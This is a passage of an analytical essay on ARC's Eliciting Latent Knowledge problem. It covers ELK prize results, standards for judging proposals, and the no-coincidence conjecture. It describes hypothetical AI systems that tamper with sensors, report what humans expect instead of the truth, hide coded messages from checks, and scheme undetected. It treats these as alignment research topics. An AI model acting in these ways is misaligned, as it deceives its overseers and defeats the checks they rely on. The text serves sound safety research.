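The tampering features show how such additions came about. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considers a proposal to hide extra sensors from the predictor's training and show their readings to the people who label the answers. The breaker replies that the AI may deduce where the sensors are, and that the simulator can predict their readings too. Another proposal is to have a second AI design experiments that would expose tampering, but that AI could tamper with the sensors itself and present the result as a discovery.

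The builder could count the steps an experiment takes, hoping that exposing old tampering takes fewer steps than new tampering. ARC supposes that an AI which spends 10N + 100 steps tampering leaves damage that takes N steps to undo. For N = 10, the AI spends 200 steps and the damage takes 10 to undo, so a short experiment reveals the problem. For N = 200, the AI spends 2,100 steps and the damage takes 200 to undo, while a quick new act of tampering takes only a little over 100. A heavily tampered-with vault could therefore look less suspicious than an untouched one.

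A third proposal compares hidden tampering with visible tampering that begins in the same way. ARC imagines an AI that first installs a device to cut off its power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code. Changing any of these actions triggers the device, so a slightly altered plan results in no tampering, and the builder has no visible version to compare with the hidden one. ARC says in the same post that it is "only claiming that these failures are possible", and leaves it to the builder to prove that they are impossible.

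A builder may also argue that some of the nine features contradict one another. Two of them seem to, since the predictor's net must be far more complicated than the humans' and yet have a simpler description. But a simulation of atoms can have both features, because its trillions of nodes can all follow the same few rules.

It is harder to see how a predictor with a short description could require an arbitrarily complex translator. If the predictor and the humans' model both have short descriptions, a short program might search for the translation that makes the two consistent. Christiano and colleagues explore a version of this idea. Suppose the predictor reasons about quarks. The reporter could record that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and come from deep in the earth, instead of listing every arrangement of quarks that counts as a diamond. It would then look for whatever in the predictor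 fits these facts. ARC expects this to help most when the predictor is very simple.

The search must also exclude the human simulator, which fits the same facts because it reproduces whatever humans expect. ARC doesn't know whether any simple rule excludes it. A builder who found such a rule could show that the two features conflict, but would also have solved much of ELK.

### How likely is the combination?

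Someone who cares about realistic failures might object that a world with all nine features would be very rare. If each feature had a 70 per cent chance of holding, and the nine were independent, the chance of all nine would be

0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent. On this view, the list rejects methods because of a world that will probably never arise.

The features are unlikely to be independent, though, because several come from the same source. A huge predictor with alien concepts would make translation longer, increase the computation it takes, and leave more tampering that humans cannot recognise. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that predictors turn out this way, in which case each feature has a 95 per cent chance of holding. Otherwise, each has a 32.5 per cent chance. The overall chance of any one feature is still 70 per cent, but the chance of all nine is now

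0.6 × 0.95⁹ + 0.4 × 0.325⁹ ≈ 0.38

or about 38 per cent, more than nine times the earlier figure.

Most counterexamples don't need all nine features either. The speed penalty fails if the translator needs more computation as the predictor grows while the simulator's inference still needs little. If those two features are independent and each has a 70 per cent chance of holding, both hold 49 per cent of the time. A developer who relied only on that penalty would therefore face a high risk even if all nine features were unlikely to occur together.

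The objection is stronger when developers combine methods. In an appendix on what it would do if it had to act at short notice, ARC suggests training several reporters with different penalties and data, and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. In an idealised version, each feature on the list would defeat exactly one method. At least one reporter would then be honest unless all nine features held, so the chance of failure would be the 4 or 38 per cent above. ARC warns that this would stop working if training rewarded any of the reporters for raising alarms. The methods might also share a weakness that is not on the list.

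The strict standard does not depend on this probability, and ARC did not try to estimate it, but it matters to someone who wants to know what the list implies about real systems.

### What 197 proposals found

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals in its contest, which ran in January and February 2022. ARC gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody received the top prize of $50,000.

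ARC gave prizes to proposals that it thought survived every counterexample on the list so far. So the nine features together could be overcome, in ARC's judgement, which it described as fuzzy and sometimes inconsistent. But ARC grouped about 90 per cent of the submissions into families and presented counterexamples for the main ones.

More than half of the winners whom ARC listed under a family of proposals suggested rewarding a reporter for being useful to another AI. For example, a second model might use the reporter's answers to guess what is going on inside the predictor. Honest answers should help, because they carry information about the world the predictor sees. The breaker replies that a dishonest reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Many entrants foresaw this and restricted the answers to a few options or required them to be consistent with one another.

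ARC then needed a stronger counterexample. Humans can check almost nothing connected to some facts, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. A reporter could invent these facts and use them as a code for the second model. The builder can exclude questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, many facts about the room are also uncertain, including whether any tampering occurred. ARC called the assumption that a reporter could exploit such facts efficiently "a substantive additional pessimistic assumption", so it gave these entries prizes. Proposals that a simple code in the wording could defeat received only honourable mentions.

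Another winner wanted the reporter's answers to change gradually when the world does. Suppose a robber raises a false screen in one second, then in half a second, and keeps halving the time. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames of the video. The translator says every time that the diamond is gone, while the simulator abruptly changes its answer once the screen goes up too fast to see. A penalty on abrupt changes would punish the simulator. But the predictor may describe the world in something like sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change inside the network and a large change in what it represents. The translator's answers could then jump too.

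Several entrants limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read. They reasoned that a reporter simulating a human needs the whole video, while an honest reporter needs only the part of the computation that concerns the diamond. If the reporter must always read the same small part, it may miss the diamond, since the predictor might store facts in a different place each time. If it may choose where to look, it can again stop once it can predict what humans will believe. ARC was unsure whether this proposal needed a new counterexample, because the objection so closely resembled the one that defeats the penalty on late variables.

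Two entries proposed compressing the predictor's state so that it held enough information to answer questions but not enough to work out what humans would see. ARC answered that the most efficient compression might simulate the human's beliefs and store only those. ARC could not say whether this would be computationally feasible in general, and said its answer relied on a further pessimistic assumption.

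Another idea was to test a reporter by altering the predictor's internal state until the reporter gave a different answer, letting the predictor continue from there, and checking whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. If the reporter now says the diamond is gone, for instance, it should also say the pedestal is empty. The breaker describes a reporter that checks one small part of the predictor for signs of interference. A change to that part can instruct the reporter to imagine that the diamond is gone, and the reporter then answers every question as a human would in that imaginary case.

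Three of the listed winners trained a series of reporters alongside gradually stronger predictors. For a simple predictor, honesty might be the easiest way to answer, and each later reporter would need only a small update to remain honest. ARC notes that this resembles a common hope among machine-learning researchers. The approach fails if the predictor develops a second way of understanding the world, such as reasoning about moving shapes in the Game of Life instead of single cells. Even if the predictor uses the new method only slightly at first, an honest reporter needs a complete new translation for it. Adding a human simulator for that part alone could be simpler, and the reporter would then be honest about some of the predictor's knowledge and dishonest about the rest.

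ARC also rejected proposals that looked for signs of human simulation inside the reporter. A programmer could scramble the simulator so thoroughly that nobody could extract its model of human beliefs or adapt it to another task. If simulating humans takes far fewer resources than translating, the scrambled version may still take fewer. This counterexample assumes only that a scrambled simulator would have a lower loss than the translator, not that training deliberately hides anything.

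Thirty-two entries overcame the published counterexamples, which counts against the charge that this was already impossible. But ARC then found new ways to defeat the main approaches, sometimes by adding assumptions that it admitted were pessimistic, and a critic could reasonably suspect that this process would never end. The entries were also less varied than their number suggests, since ARC said that most of them explored approaches it had already considered. The contest therefore tested a handful of ideas many times, which is weak evidence about ideas that nobody proposed.

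### Prediction, regret and honest reporting

A proof that no strategy could pass the strict test would settle the matter, and the no-free-lunch theorem looks like such a proof. A machine-learning researcher, commenting on Shlegeris's list of reasons for worst-case thinking, wrote that the theorem usually makes it impossible to solve learning problems under worst-case assumptions.

Suppose a program has seen a thousand cases, each labelled yes or no, and must predict the next one. The thousand labels are consistent with a world in which the next answer is yes and with another in which it is no, so any prediction is wrong in one of them. If every possible pattern of labels is equally likely, every program gets unseen cases right half the time on average. Learning works in practice because some patterns are more likely than others, and because programs have inductive biases that suit the likely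 ones.

The researcher accepted that one might assume the worst case for some particular part of the environment, but objected to assuming it for everything. In another comment, the researcher expected most worst-case assumptions to make the problem impossible, and had more hope in assumptions that experiments support.

Another participant replied that it depends on the goal. Nobody can predict well in every world, but it is possible to have low regret in every world. Regret measures a learner against the best of a set of available rules:

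regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best rule in hindsight

A standard method gives each rule a weight, reduces the weights of rules that make mistakes, and follows a rule chosen at random in proportion to the weights. With N rules and T rounds, where the loss on each round lies between 0 and 1, a suitably tuned version has an expected regret of at most

√(T × ln N / 2)

whatever the sequence of cases. For 100 rules and 10,000 rounds, this is about 152 extra mistakes, or 1.5 per cent of the rounds. If even the best rule is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the learner may also be wrong 40 per cent of the time, and still meet the guarantee. The participant hoped that not being deliberately killed by one's robot was a similarly sensible goal, though whether it is achievable remained to be seen.

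ELK's goal resembles that of the regret problem, since in both the answer has to be as good as something that already exists. The reporter only has to avoid contradicting what the predictor knows, so a breaker cannot win by describing a theft that the predictor failed to foresee. In each test case, ARC also describes an honest reporter, which corresponds to the best available rule in the regret problem.

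But a learner with low regret finds out after every round how well each rule did, whereas an ELK developer never learns the true answers to the questions that matter. Suppose the available rules are the human simulator and the direct translator. Both make the same number of mistakes on the labelled cases, so the weights never favour either, and the regret is zero whichever one the learner follows. The simulator is wrong on an unlabelled case in which the diamond has gone, but the regret guarantee does not cover that case because the learner receives no loss for it.

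Judged by the labels alone, ELK looks like the impossible problem, which fits ARC's suspicion that no amount of better data will solve it. The comparison weakens once the training method can look inside the predictor. The no-free-lunch argument requires two worlds that the learner cannot tell apart but that have different correct answers. A method that examines internal computation can tell apart two predictors that give the same video but contain different information about the diamond. To make the argument work, a critic would need a case in which the same predictor and the same humans allow two different honest answers.

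Such a case would be hard to construct without making it unclear what the predictor knows. If its computation fits "the diamond is there" just as well as "the diamond is gone", the predictor does not seem to know either one. Christiano similarly observed that arguments for the impossibility of ELK often involve murky cases where it is unclear whether the model knows. Those cases would not count as counterexamples under ARC's rules, which require the model to know that its answer is wrong.

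This defence assumes that an honest reporter exists. Christiano and colleagues admit they cannot say precisely what the translator's rules should be, or why such rules should exist. Their intuition is that the predictor's net and the humans' net both predict well because both correspond to reality, so it should be possible to translate from one net to reality and from there to the other. They avoid the general question by using cases such as the Game of Life, where the right translation is obvious.

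Even in those cases, the existence of an honest reporter doesn't guarantee that training can find it. Knowing that one of a lock's trillion combinations opens it is little help to someone who can't tell when a guess is right. ELK falls between the two problems in the thread. A solution exists, as in the regret problem, but there is no feedback on the cases that matter. Success then depends on whether the predictor's internal structure provides enough evidence to make up for the missing feedback, and the no-free-lunch theorem doesn't settle that.

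In the same thread, the machine-learning researcher also pointed out that the method that does best in the worst case may be easy to find and still be unacceptably bad. For example, a vault that never opens or closes anything might have the best worst case because every alternative could go wrong. ARC asks for an acceptable result in every world, which is much harder to achieve. It also requires that the model still predict well and take little more compute to train, which rules out trivial solutions of this sort.

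### Impossible, or only unsolved?

Part of the difficulty might come from ARC's limit on the resources a strategy can use. A reader asked for an example of a strategy that solves ELK but uses too many resources, hoping someone could then make it more efficient. An ARC researcher didn't have one that would work for arbitrarily capable AI. The researcher said that helping humans do science feels as if it works with enough computation, and that ARC stresses efficiency to explain why it rejects this strategy, since it would otherwise have to "get into increasingly weird counterexamples".

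This is a significant concession, because if computation is unlimited, the breaker may still have a reply, but only by describing stranger and stranger situations, and fewer people will agree that such a reply should count. But the researcher did not expect a very slow solution to be much easier to find than a fast one. Most ways of using more computation can require arbitrarily large amounts of it in the worst case, so raising the limit by a fixed factor leaves the problem largely unchanged.

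In December 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution is possible at perhaps 50 per cent, so he thought the critics were about as likely to be right as wrong. But he also told the reader who thought arbitrarily complex translation made ELK intractable that he did not know of any case that seemed impossible. If someone found one, he would want to change the problem statement rather than quietly limit it to solvable cases.

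The contest should have changed those odds only slightly. Suppose that if a solution exists, there was a 5 per cent chance that one of the entrants would find it within two months. Starting from 50 per cent, their failure lowers the chance that a solution exists to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 0.49

or 49 per cent. If a much longer effort had an even chance of finding an existing solution, its failure would lower the figure to a third. Failed proposals are a slow way to learn that a problem is impossible, and ARC has since expressed some of its hopes as formal conjectures, which a proof or a counterexample could settle directly.

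## Standards proposed between the two

A standard can be easier to pass than the strict one without depending entirely on guesses about what training will produce. It can specify in advance which worlds a strategy may ignore, or state how often the strategy may fail. Researchers have suggested several ways to do this, and ARC already uses some of them.

### Stories that contradict no assumption

The set W of worlds that the strict standard covers depends partly on which assumptions people state in advance. Write W(A) for the worlds that satisfy a list of assumptions A. A strategy S passes if

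F(S, w) = 0 for every world w in W(A)

Each new assumption may remove some worlds and make the test easier.

In his essay on methodology, Christiano explains how he adds to his list of assumptions. When every algorithm looks doomed and he has no new ideas, he returns to his failure stories and fills in details to see whether they hold together. If a story conflicts with something he believes about the world, he may add that belief as an assumption and discard every story that violates it. One such assumption is "strategy stealing", which is roughly that people with aligned AI can copy whatever strategies a misaligned AI might use to gain influence.

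In one of Christiano's stories, an AI hacks the cameras that humans use to judge its plans. To test the story, he asks how the AI would do it. It might change configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and send an innocent-looking email that asks an outside attacker for help. He finds no contradiction in this, and thinks such hacking is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain.

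He includes a much stranger story to show how far he will stretch the word "plausible". It is a counterexample to imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to people's own model of the world that best helps them predict the data. In the story, an AI models the world atom by atom and predicts what people will do by simulating their atoms. It can also easily read the training data off the simulation, perhaps by finding the simulated computer that stores the video. It therefore never has to work out which atoms make up a person or a diamond.

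Imitative generalisation prefers a change that is probable in itself and predicts the data well. We can measure both in bits, so that the best change has the lowest total:

total = bits to describe the change + bits to record the data, given the change

Suppose the atomic model and the reading procedure take 1 million bits, and the data encoded using them take 5 million, for a total of 6 million. A dictionary that translates atoms into diamonds and people might take another 20,000 bits. The dictionary doesn't improve predictions, so the data still take 5 million bits and the total rises to 6.02 million. The search therefore drops the dictionary. People can use the resulting model to predict the video, but not to find out whether the diamond is there.

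Christiano rejected this version because the AI would have to simulate its own computer. If storing the position of one atom takes at least one atom of memory, a computer that recorded all of its own atoms would have no memory left for the rest of the room.

Imitative generalisation failed despite the contradiction. In the weaker version, where the AI reasons partly in rough terms but still in alien concepts, the dictionary would add bits without improving the predictions. Christiano decided this version could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

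Under this standard, a builder gains little by finding a contradiction in the breaker's story if the breaker can tell another story with the same difficulty. The builder needs an assumption that removes the difficulty itself. Wentworth's hypothesis that very different learners arrive at the same concepts might do this if it implies that a good predictive model must contain a concept of "diamond". Christiano wants people who rely on such assumptions to state them and to explain precisely why a proposal's failure in an unrealistic story is acceptable. Researchers may be tempted to adopt an assumption just because it makes the problem solvable, so each one needs its own evidence.

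### When nobody can think of a failure

Christiano also has to decide how much detail makes a story plausible. A story as vague as "the algorithm didn't work and then something bad happened" could be told about any algorithm, but the breaker can't be required to specify the whole model, because nobody can fill in a billion parameters. Christiano works somewhere in between, and sometimes accepts a general argument in place of more detail, such as that a big enough model could certainly compute a particular quantity.

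Another commenter on the essay pointed out that a strategy with no plausible failure is different from a strategy for which nobody can think of one. Ruling out every plausible story seems to require understanding how the algorithm behaves, which is the hard work that Christiano hoped to avoid. Let K be the set of failure cases that people have described so far. Researchers can check whether

F(S, w) = 0 for every world w in K

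by going through the list, but they can't check the plausible cases that nobody has thought of.

Christiano replied that the difference would not matter until someone had an algorithm with no known failure, which he thought was a long way off. Researchers would then try to explain why no failure story could exist. If they found a good explanation, they might have a strong argument that the algorithm was safe. If not, they would have to keep looking for a failure or an explanation, and should give more priority to applied work.

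The Alignment Research Center (ARC) required contest entries to survive only the published counterexamples. It also advised anyone proposing a regulariser to have in mind at least one concrete case, with all the listed features, in which the regulariser prefers the direct translator. One worked case is much easier to produce than an argument about every case, and it can expose a mistake quickly. But surviving the published counterexamples means little if few people have searched for failures.

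### Who has to show what

Two people who agree on how much risk is acceptable can still disagree about a proposal if they disagree about who must provide the evidence. Suppose both will accept a strategy if the chance of a dishonest reporter is below 1 per cent, but the evidence shows only that the chance is between 0.1 and 60 per cent. The strategy fails if the builder must show that it is acceptable, because the chance might be 60 per cent, but it passes if the breaker must show that it is unacceptable, because the chance might be 0.1 per cent.

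ARC puts the burden on the builder, who may meet it under the contest rules by arguing that training would not realistically produce the bad reporter. The ELK report also allows some arguments about realism. For example, it models human learning as a series of changes to a Bayes net, although real learning is much more complicated. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues say that a builder may point out an important property of human learning that this model omits and demand a test case that includes it. The breaker then has to do more work, though in this instance they doubt that the extra detail would change the result.

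Reversing the burden of proof would be risky for systems that nobody has built. A breaker in 2021 could not have shown that a superhuman predictor was likely to have alien concepts, because none existed to examine. If the rule had required such evidence, developers could have approved almost any strategy for future models by pointing out that there was none.

Under a more moderate rule, the breaker would have to explain why training would reward the bad model. Following ARC's advice to look for cases where "you get what you train for" usually produces such an explanation, and the advice already separates the human simulator from a reporter that answers "banana" in 2022. The breaker would also have to explain why an alien predictor would do well, perhaps because its concepts give better predictions for the same amount of computation. Giving these explanations is easier than estimating a probability,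 but requiring them excludes models that we have no reason to expect training to favour.

### Limits on the gap between predictor and human

Several of the worst conditions in the contest rules allow a gap between the predictor and the humans to be arbitrarily large. An intermediate standard could cap each gap. It might require a strategy to work whenever the predictor has at most 10¹² nodes, or whenever the dictionary between the predictor's concepts and the humans' takes at most a billion bits.

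Developers can check some of these limits more easily than others. They choose how many parameters a model has and how much computation it uses, so they know before training whether it exceeds a limit on either. But nobody knows how to measure the length of the shortest dictionary between a network's concepts and human ones, and if developers could write down that dictionary, they would already have the direct translator.

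A strategy that works only up to a certain size is also temporary, because models keep growing. Suppose it works for predictors up to a thousand times the size of today's, and the largest predictors quadruple in size every year. They would pass the limit after about five years, since 4⁵ is 1,024. That could be long enough to find a better method, but developers would have to stop using the old one in time, and their competitors might not wait for a replacement.

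Another possibility is to limit the translator's cost relative to the predictor's, so that

cost of translator ≤ c × cost of predictor + h

where c is a small fraction and h depends only on the humans' model. Christiano's hope that the translator needs no more than the predictor already does, apart from an amount for the human model, has roughly this form. If it is right, an honest reporter can always be affordable. But the limit does not guarantee that training will find that reporter. A penalty on computation would still choose the simulator wherever it is cheaper than the translator, as it was in the earlier example of a predictor with 10 trillion nodes.

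### What the model has to know

Christiano's hope depends on his definition of knowledge. A narrower definition leaves the reporter with less to translate. In 2022, a participant in the discussion of ELK's computational complexity distinguished levels of difficulty based partly on how narrowly knowledge is defined. Christiano compared two of these levels with ARC's definition, which counts only facts that the model uses to get a lower loss.

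On the first level, the model has to know something about its own knowledge. ARC's definition doesn't require this, because a predictor's output might depend on an estimate of where the diamond is even if nothing in the network represents that dependence. A model might also be able to describe a belief that it never uses, which would count on the first level but not for ARC. The second level is broader than ARC's definition because the model doesn't have to use what it knows. For example, the predictor's internal state might happen to contain the colour of the robber's van, which never affects the video. A reporter would have to reveal the colour on the second level but not under ARC's definition.

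ARC's definition avoids requiring the reporter to extract every fact someone could compute from the predictor's state. It also leaves out some things the owners might want to know. If nothing on camera ever depends on whether a robber takes the diamond, a predictor could predict the video perfectly without modeling whether the theft happens. An honest reporter might then be unable to say whether the diamond is safe, and ARC would not count this as a failure to elicit knowledge.

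The participant hoped that a good definition of knowledge would lead fairly easily to a solution. Christiano agreed that this was possible and that it was a good reason to work on the definition.

### Worst case only where knowledge runs out

The realistic standard needs D, the distribution over the worlds that training produces, and nobody knows D. But researchers may know something about it, and they could require a strategy to work for every distribution that fits what they know. Let M be the set of those distributions. The requirement is

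Pr[F(S, w) = 1] ≤ ε, with w drawn from D, for every D in M

If M contains only one distribution, this is the realistic standard with a stated tolerance. If M contains every distribution over W, it includes those that always produce one particular world, so for any ε below 1 the strategy has to succeed in every world, which is the strict standard. Researchers can move from the strict standard towards the realistic one by removing distributions from M as they learn more about D.

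Jacob Steinhardt, the machine-learning researcher who objected that worst-case assumptions usually make learning impossible, calls this approach "partial specification". He and Percy Liang used it in a 2016 paper on estimating a model's error rate from unlabelled cases. They assumed roughly that each case has three parts that are independent of one another once the right answer is fixed, and very little else about the distribution.

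A simplified version shows how such an assumption can replace labels. Suppose three checkers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent and equally common on both answers. Let m₁₂ be the proportion of questions on which checkers 1 and 2 agree minus the proportion on which they disagree, and define m₁₃ and m₂₃ in the same way. The proportion that checker 1 gets right, minus the proportion it gets wrong, is

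√(m₁₂ × m₁₃ / m₂₃)

If checkers 1 and 2 agree on 74 per cent of questions, 1 and 3 on 66 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 62 per cent, the three values of m are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Without using the right answer to any question, the formula gives 0.8, so checker 1 is right 90 per cent of the time.

The method fails on human simulators, the reporters that ELK is about. If all three reporters are human simulators, they agree on every question, so each m is 1 and the formula rates each as perfectly accurate, even on plans where the diamond is gone. They all copy the same human beliefs, so their mistakes are not independent. A builder using this method would need a reason to expect the reporters to make different mistakes.

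Steinhardt thought the statistical assumptions in his paper were not really reasonable and made the method far too brittle in practice. He also pointed out that partial specification is usually much harder than working with the data one has. He expected that, with the techniques available soon after the ELK report, even a fairly restricted adversary would defeat any language model that still did well on ordinary tests.

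### All but a stated fraction

Another participant in the thread with Steinhardt suggested a standard based on quantiles. A quantile is the level of performance a system reaches in a stated share of cases. Engineers who run websites often measure speed this way, and might promise that 99 per cent of pages will load within a second. The participant thought theorists had neglected this approach outside a few areas.

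A quantile does not limit how bad the remaining cases can be. The other 1 per cent of pages could take an hour to load without breaking the website's promise. That may be acceptable for web pages, but ELK is meant to prevent rare disasters. A standard that ignored the worst 1 per cent of training runs would allow a 1 per cent chance of a dishonest reporter, however much harm the reporter could do.

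One of the areas the participant mentioned is PAC learning, which stands for "probably approximately correct" and uses two tolerances instead of one. Applied to a reporter, it would require

Pr[the reporter is wrong about more than a fraction ε of plans] ≤ δ

where the probability is over training runs. Separate tolerances suit ELK because a planner searches for the reporter's mistakes and nothing searches for bad training runs. So ε has to be extremely small, while developers can choose δ according to how much risk they accept.

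The two tolerances can still be very demanding. In the earlier example, a planner that tried a million plans needed a reporter that was wrong about fewer than one in 100 million. Suppose developers want to establish this by testing, with at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of approving a worse reporter. They would need

ln(5,000) / 10⁻⁸ ≈ 850 million

random test plans without a single mistake. They would also have to know whether the diamond was really there in each test, including those where the tampering was invisible. Even then, the result would apply only to plans drawn in the same way as the test plans, and a planner that improved its plans step by step would not draw them that way.

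### A conjecture with exceptions on one side

Later work by the Alignment Research Center (ARC) avoids the problem of labels by looking for an explanation of how the predictor reaches its predictions. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) divides this approach into three tasks: defining what an explanation is, finding sufficiently specific explanations of a model's important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation. In the SmartVault, the predictor usually predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond is there. If it predicts one because a thief has put a picture over the lens, the usual explanation does not apply, and the owners could reject the plan. ARC regarded finding the explanations as the main technical risk because it had no simple intuitive reason to think that it could find them.

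*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* (2024), from the Alignment Research Center, says that the method can work in the worst case only if every possible behaviour has an explanation. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle, after an idea of the mathematician Timothy Gowers. The explanations need not be proofs, which ARC considers too strict a standard to be feasible. If the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of pi instead of 10 per cent, for example, Gowers would expect a reason, even if nobody could prove it.

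The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns a version of this into a precise conjecture. It concerns reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that never give the same output for two different inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit that takes 3n bits and outputs 3n bits. Let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. The conjecture is that some verification algorithm V, which runs in polynomial time, takes C and a string of advice a, and satisfies two conditions:

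- For every C that has property P, some string a of length polynomial in the size of C makes V(C, a) = 1.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, no string a makes V(C, a) = 1.

The advice serves as an explanation. Polynomial time and length mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

Property P would be an astonishing coincidence in a random circuit. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, and each has about a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of giving an output that does too. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of all the possible strings, the chance that none of them does is

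(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, this probability is less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. A circuit that flips every bit has the property because an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones, which is easy to explain. ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure like this that a short piece of advice can describe.

The conjecture requires V to accept an explanation for every circuit that has property P, but it allows V to accept explanations for some circuits that lack P. Some mistakes of this kind are unavoidable. Consider a circuit that leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. Only 2ⁿ scrambled strings matter, and the chance that none of them ends in n zeros is about 1/e, so about 37 per cent of such circuits have P purely by chance. V must accept all of these, and because the only visible structure is the unchanged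 bits, it will probably accept the other 63 per cent as well. This does little harm to the conjecture because almost no random circuits leave a third of their bits unchanged.

If V could never make such mistakes, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists believe is false. NP = coNP would imply that whenever a search of a certain general kind has no solution, a short proof exists that it has none. ARC has therefore relaxed a worst-case requirement where it probably could not be met.

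The 99 per cent figure matters less than it appears to if *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* is right. It proves, under a plausible extra assumption, that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. But the tolerance for error applies to random circuits, and a trained network is not a random circuit. A verifier that made mistakes on one random circuit in a billion might still make many on the networks that gradient descent produces. One commenter thought that ARC should show that the abstract conjecture implies the result it wants about neural networks, and sketched a version about transformers.

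The principle also doesn't apply to every surprising fact. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, gave the example of an event that should happen 1 per cent of the time and takes 10 bits to specify. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descriptions of that length, so about ten such events should occur by chance, and only an excess over that number needs explaining.

The evidence for the conjecture so far is slight. Eric Neyman, also at ARC, reported experiments on small circuits with property P, generated by a method that a reader had suggested. The structure responsible for the property was immediately obvious, but larger circuits could hide their structure better. The notes *refuting NCP* predict that the principle will hold for many "squishy systems" but not in general. A counterexample would be hard to exhibit, because showing that a particular circuit has the property might also explain why it does. Neyman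 observed that someone could still refute the conjecture by proving that every verifier misses some circuit, without identifying the circuit. ARC says that a refutation might make it lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction.

### Matolcsi's objections

David Matolcsi, who worked as a theoretical researcher at ARC for a little more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) why he became sceptical. He finds the no-coincidence principle dubious but at least somewhat plausible in mathematics. Mathematicians have long used informal arguments to judge whether unproved statements are likely to be true, but nobody has created a formal language for such arguments, and he thinks creating one would be a revolutionary achievement.

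Matolcsi worries more about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appeared together in its training data. The full reason involves an election and the history that led to it, which the network does not contain, so an explanation of the network has to include the pattern as a brute fact. But if brute facts are allowed, an explanation might also include the brute fact that the model behaves nicely whenever someone asks it to, which would not show whether the model is deceiving people. ARC needs a way to allow the first fact without allowing the second, and Matolcsi feared that the project would fail there.

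He also doubted that an explanation of limited size could cover the right things. One defender answered that training already solves a similar problem, because a network learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules by reducing its loss, without being told. The sceptical reply was that an explanation has a harder job. It must cover any scheming by the model, even if the scheming doesn't help performance, without wasting space on the countless other details that don't help performance either.

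Matolcsi also objected that if a vault AI designs a new AI or hires people, the explanation for the vault's success might be that the new AI or the employees are pursuing the goal they were given. That explanation would still hold if they began to pursue it by illegitimate means. Matolcsi reported that people at ARC usually gave their ambitious plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, which he agreed would make it clearly worth pursuing. His own estimate was much lower, though he thought the work might produce useful techniques anyway.

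### What ARC requires now

In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to Matolcsi that the agenda had become bolder and easier to falsify. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as brute regularities, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system. For instance, an explanation should let researchers predict how much a chess program's chance of winning falls if it loses its queen, more accurately than they could by playing out a set of games. Only facts about data from an unknown source may remain unexplained.

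ARC also expects an explanation to grow with the network. For a network with a trillion parameters, it hopes for an explanation of about a trillion parameters that can be used to answer typical questions about the network's behaviour. A very specific question that takes n bits to state may need about n more bits of advice. ARC no longer tries to decide in advance which behaviours should take up space in the explanation, because it wants a single explanation of the whole network.

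The researcher's answer about brute facts relies on an argument about realism. The training data might have come from a process that discarded every example on which the model would have behaved badly, which would make the model's good behaviour a brute fact about the data. But a description of that process would be about as complicated as the model itself, and the researcher argued that no machine-learning system would learn such a complicated hypothesis when simpler facts, such as "Obama" following "Barack", are available. A builder in the original game could make the same kind of argument, but would have to support it.

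ARC therefore still seeks a method that works whatever a network has learned, and makes worst-case assumptions where a method's success depends on unknown facts about how future AI will generalise. But it doesn't demand a correct answer to every question, a verifier that never makes mistakes, or an explanation of every fact about the data. The researcher also said that the agenda cannot guarantee that AI systems built by other AIs will be aligned, and described it as a way of aligning systems "in the current paradigm". By June 2026, ARC described its research simply as work on formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour.

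In a 2024 description of its methods, the Alignment Research Center acknowledged that its worst-case approach might "completely miss" strategies that depend on important structure in realistic models. An intermediate standard could allow some of those strategies if researchers could state the structure as an assumption and test it.

### One counterexample under each standard

The same case can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a builder proposes a penalty on the reporter's computation. The breaker describes a predictor so large that translating from it takes a lot of computation, and a human simulator that can answer every training question with very little. Training then produces the simulator.

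| Standard | Does the case defeat the speed penalty? |
|---|---|
| Strict | Yes, because the case is consistent |
| Plausible story | Yes, unless it contradicts a stated assumption, such as a limit on predictor size |
| No known failure | Yes, since the case is now on the list |
| Builder must show the case is unrealistic | Yes, until the builder finds training questions that are expensive for the simulator |
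| Breaker must show the case is likely | No, until the breaker has evidence about large predictors and real training questions |
| Limit on the predictor's size | Only if the limit is above the size at which translation becomes more expensive than simulation |
| Limit on the translator's cost relative to the predictor's | Yes, because the translator can meet the limit and still cost more than the simulator |
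| Partial specification | Yes, if any distribution that fits the known facts makes such cases more common than ε |
| All but a stated fraction | Only if such cases make up more than that fraction of training runs |
| Realistic | Only if gradient descent would plausibly produce both models |
| ARC's search for explanations | The case is no obstacle to this different strategy, because an explanation may grow with the predictor; a breaker would need a network whose behaviour has no explanation of manageable size |

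## What trained networks show about the disputed premises

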